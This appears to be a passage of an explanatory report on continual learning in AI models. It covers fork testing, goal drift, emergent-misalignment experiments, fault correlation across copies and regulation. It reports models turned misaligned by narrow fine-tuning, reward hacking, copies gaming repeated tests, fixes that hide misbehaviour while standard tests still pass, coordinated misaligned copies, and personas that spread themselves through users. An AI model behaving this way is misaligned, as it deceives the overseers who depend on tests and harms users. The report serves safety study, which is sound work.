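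The developer could instead test 50 randomly chosen forks each week. If ten of the 1,000 had developed a fault, the developer would have a 40% chance of testing at least one of them in the first week and about a 95% chance within six weeks. This would work for spotting a common problem, but if only the accounting firm's fork had gone wrong, it would take an average of 20 weeks to be tested.

A small update might not need a full test. Oxford AIGI suggests evaluating a copy again only when it drifts past a set limit from the version that evaluators tested. It also suggests checking whether the parts of the network that produce refusals still work, which could be faster than asking the copy thousands of questions. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking those parts through repeated training.

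Chan warns that a copy might also adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. The developer can switch off learning during a test, but keeping only the versions that pass still favours copies that do well on that particular test. Using new questions each time would help.

Chan thinks some existing methods could help, including programs that screen a model's answers as it works and metamorphic testing, which checks that a model treats two cases alike when they differ only in something irrelevant. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. Metamorphic testing seems well suited to forks, because the developer could check whether a fork treats two similar suppliers equally without knowing every firm's house rules. But Chan says nobody has applied these methods to continual learning, and she doubts they would be enough.

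### Three ways goals could change

Most of these tests look for changes in behaviour, but a copy's goals could change too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this could happen through training pressure while the copy is working, reflection on its values, or the spread of goals between instances, though it supports these mostly with argument rather than empirical evidence.

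A developer can choose training tasks that encourage honesty and remove those that reward cheating, but at work the copy learns to do whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their hours because they are paid by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. If the accounting firm rewards its copy for finishing the books quickly, the copy might come to treat careful checks as obstacles. The essay suggests continuing some character training after release to help keep the model's values and personality stable.

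Reflection could change a copy's goals even without bad incentives. A copy may find that being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and decide that one always comes first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls the general process value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who try to maximise total welfare. The result can be admirable, such as more concern for animals, but it can also be terrible. A continual learner could keep such conclusions in its notes or weights.

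The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent might think carefully about how to do a job without questioning whether the job is worth doing. But the essay argues that choosing a method often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worthwhile, and that an agent could apply the same habit to its main goals.

Values could also spread from one instance to another. The essay describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to post texts online that helped other people bring out the same persona. Instances that shared a memory store would not need a human go-between. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that shared training could also spread values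 that no instance meant to pass on.

How dangerous these changes are depends on the kind of learning. The essay calls updates bounded if a copy can move only a limited distance from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what the copy has learned. Updates can also be individual or shared with other copies. A short file of notes at the accounting firm is bounded, legible and individual, so a partner could find a line about skipping approvals and delete it. The essay considers the risks much greater when a common model trains without limit on every firm's work, because its updates are unbounded, opaque and shared. It treats these distinctions as matters of degree.

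Storing what an agent learns in notes is not always safer than storing it in weights, because an agent whose entire experience is in text files could copy those files and start new agents like itself without stealing any weights.

According to the essay, continual learning should also have some benefits. If an agent's memories were readable, a developer could see what it knows as well as what it does. If a copy handled a new situation badly, the developer could quickly train it to do better, which might work more reliably than adding another instruction. A copy that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest. But methods that teach skills well might not teach values as well.

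### Experiments on narrow training with broad effects

The strongest experimental evidence on changed values comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers all contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. On a set of selected questions, the share of misaligned answers, meaning those that conflicted with what the developer intended, rose from zero before the training to 20% after it. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after training was about 50%.

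Betley and colleagues trained other copies on the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure examples, for instance to teach a class. These copies did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. Copies trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned either. The researchers therefore suspect that a model learns from the apparent intention behind its answers. An accounting copy that learns to enter false dates because staff keep accepting them might be more likely to become misaligned than one that writes examples of fraud for a training course.

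Betley and colleagues also looked for a point to stop training before the wider damage began. Copies of an open Qwen model trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 training steps. Their code had begun to differ earlier, but performance on the programming task kept improving afterwards. Stopping early would therefore leave the task only partly learned, and the researchers doubt it would be a good remedy.

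The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before training and r′ the share afterwards. A model with no change scores 0, and one that always behaves badly scores 1. For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2.

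The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Scores stayed near zero for models trained on good answers to the same prompts, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Model size had no clear effect. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, because its results on three general tests fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual design, which the adapters could change only in part. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and other language models graded the answers.

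A single overall score can also hide a serious problem. When Domingues and colleagues used Betley's eight original questions, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on average, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 across all datasets but scored 0.425 on deception. A developer that checks 1,000 forks with one short test could overlook different faults in different forks.

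There is some evidence that a developer could predict such changes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This gives some support to the monitors that Pacchiardi and colleagues want, although it concerns only one round of training.

Repairing a misaligned model may be harder. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was running. Two versions of this method lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

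Domingues et al. cite two findings especially relevant to copies at work. MacDiarmid et al. (2025) found that reward hacking in a company's real training environments can lead to emergent misalignment. Cursor's Composer also learned to exploit faults in its reward, though Cursor's account doesn't mention wider misalignment. Dubiński et al. (2026) found that some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in certain kinds of context. A fork could therefore pass its weekly test and still behave badly with one client.

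Domingues and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, so limiting the number of weights that can change does not reliably limit changes in a copy's behaviour. A limit on drift would have to be based on measurements of that behaviour.

These experiments mostly used prepared datasets full of bad examples, while a firm's records would contain mostly sound work. They show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often training on months of ordinary accounting would do so. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) warns that the damage to safety alignment could accumulate with repeated training. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about reflection on values or about goals that spread through shared memories.

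### When copies are alike and when they differ

If work can change a copy's values, it matters whether all copies change in the same way. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably all be about equally well aligned. He reasoned that because training costs far more than copying, most organisations would use copies of an existing system or imitate its maker's methods. If the original had bad goals, nearly all the others would too. Similar systems might also cooperate easily, so misaligned ones could wait and act together, and people would get no warning from an earlier failure.

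A critic replied that systems could share a design and still differ in their values, because developers would fine-tune them on different data. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly affects which of its abilities it uses and shouldn't change its basic alignment. Later experiments on emergent misalignment count against this answer, at least for current models. Betley and colleagues produced both well-behaved and badly misaligned copies of one model by changing only the training examples.

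*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* forecasts more variety for a similar reason. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all trained on much the same data, and expects copies to diverge as their experience differs. Copies could both inherit faults from the pretrained state and develop faults of their own.

Suppose that 1,000 firms use a model, and that training on a year of work has a 1% chance of giving any one model a serious fault. If the firms all share one model, there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected and a 99% chance that none are. If each firm has its own fork and the forks develop faults independently, the expected number of affected firms is still ten, but it is almost certain that at least one is affected.

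A shared fault is more dangerous if the failures together do more harm than 1,000 separate mistakes would. For instance, if every copy wrongly approved the same type of payment, a criminal could steal from all the firms in one night. But a shared fault is also easier to study and fix, because all 1,000 firms can report it and one correction reaches everyone. Faults in separate forks do less damage at once, but each may need its own test and correction.

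A developer could reduce the work of evaluation by testing the pretrained state thoroughly and testing each fork mainly for changes from it. It could also give several forks the same invoice and investigate when one fork's output differed from the others'. This comparison would miss any fault that all the forks had inherited, and it would sometimes flag a fork that was correctly following its own firm's rules. Merging the forks would leave only one model to test, but any fault that survived the merge would reach every firm.

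### Internal use and public release

The essay on safety predicts that developers will mostly keep the riskiest learners, those with unbounded and opaque updates, for internal use. A company would give outside access only to trusted partners with difficult problems, such as cancer research. Everyone else would receive frozen snapshots, released about as often as the company can test them properly. Bounded and legible learning, such as notes, could then handle most office work.

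The essay's forecast applies only in a world without strong pressure from competitors or regulators. The essay predicts that once continual learning is common, somebody will release open models with unbounded updates. If those models are much better at their jobs, companies may have to offer something similar. The pressure to release early that Patel describes would also push companies to do this.

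Current products support parts of both views. Cursor's Composer learns from public feedback, but its users receive a series of tested snapshots. This cycle resembles the essay's scenario, except that Composer learns from the public instead of from internal work. Companies that train a fork for each customer depart further from the scenario, because the value of their product comes from learning from that customer's work.

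Snapshots would satisfy customers who mainly want a more skilful accountant. They would be less useful to a firm that wanted its copy to remember a particular client, although private notes could partly make up for this. The commercial pressure to release unbounded learners therefore depends on how much better weight updates are than notes. Keeping such a system internal doesn't remove the danger, and the essay leaves open whether internal or public use would cause more harm.

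### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act allows for systems that learn after release. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the original assessment. The provider must also monitor the system in use and limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system later learns from.

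Oxford AIGI is therefore only partly right that the Act assumes a clear line between development and deployment. But the exception requires the provider to know roughly what the system will learn. A provider could plan for a loan-scoring system to update on new repayment records and set limits on its error rate, but it could hardly list everything that 1,000 general-purpose copies might learn in different offices. Checking invoices would also normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

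American law takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should also state whether a change will apply to all devices or differ between locations, a distinction that resembles the choice between a shared model and separate forks.

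Such plans work best when a system has one clear task. A device that looks for tumours can be retested on the same scans after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and others to run standard tests on medical devices while they learn and keep monitoring them after approval. No comparable set of tests could cover everything a general office assistant does.

Rules for general-purpose AI have a different weakness. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra rules. This measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. A year of training on the accounting firm's records would barely increase the total computation beyond that spent on pretraining, even if the fork learned something dangerous.

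Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows most about preventing such changes but no longer controls the copy. Rules about the developer's conduct as a company could also fail to cover such changes if they apply only to what it does before release.

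Records of each update would help settle such cases. If the software company had saved the agent's adapter every week, investigators could test the old versions to find out when the discrimination began. The training records, however, might contain private information about the agent's clients. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies and warns that this could also threaten privacy. Regulators could instead limit the ways developers allow their models to change.

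Patel thinks it would be a mistake to settle on safety rules now, because nobody knows how the technology will look in a few years. If governments do want to check AI companies, he prefers monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release. If a model changed every five hours, an inspector who came every three months would see only one of about 440 versions. Besides the current model, the inspector would therefore have to examine the company's records of earlier versions and its methods for testing and reversing updates.
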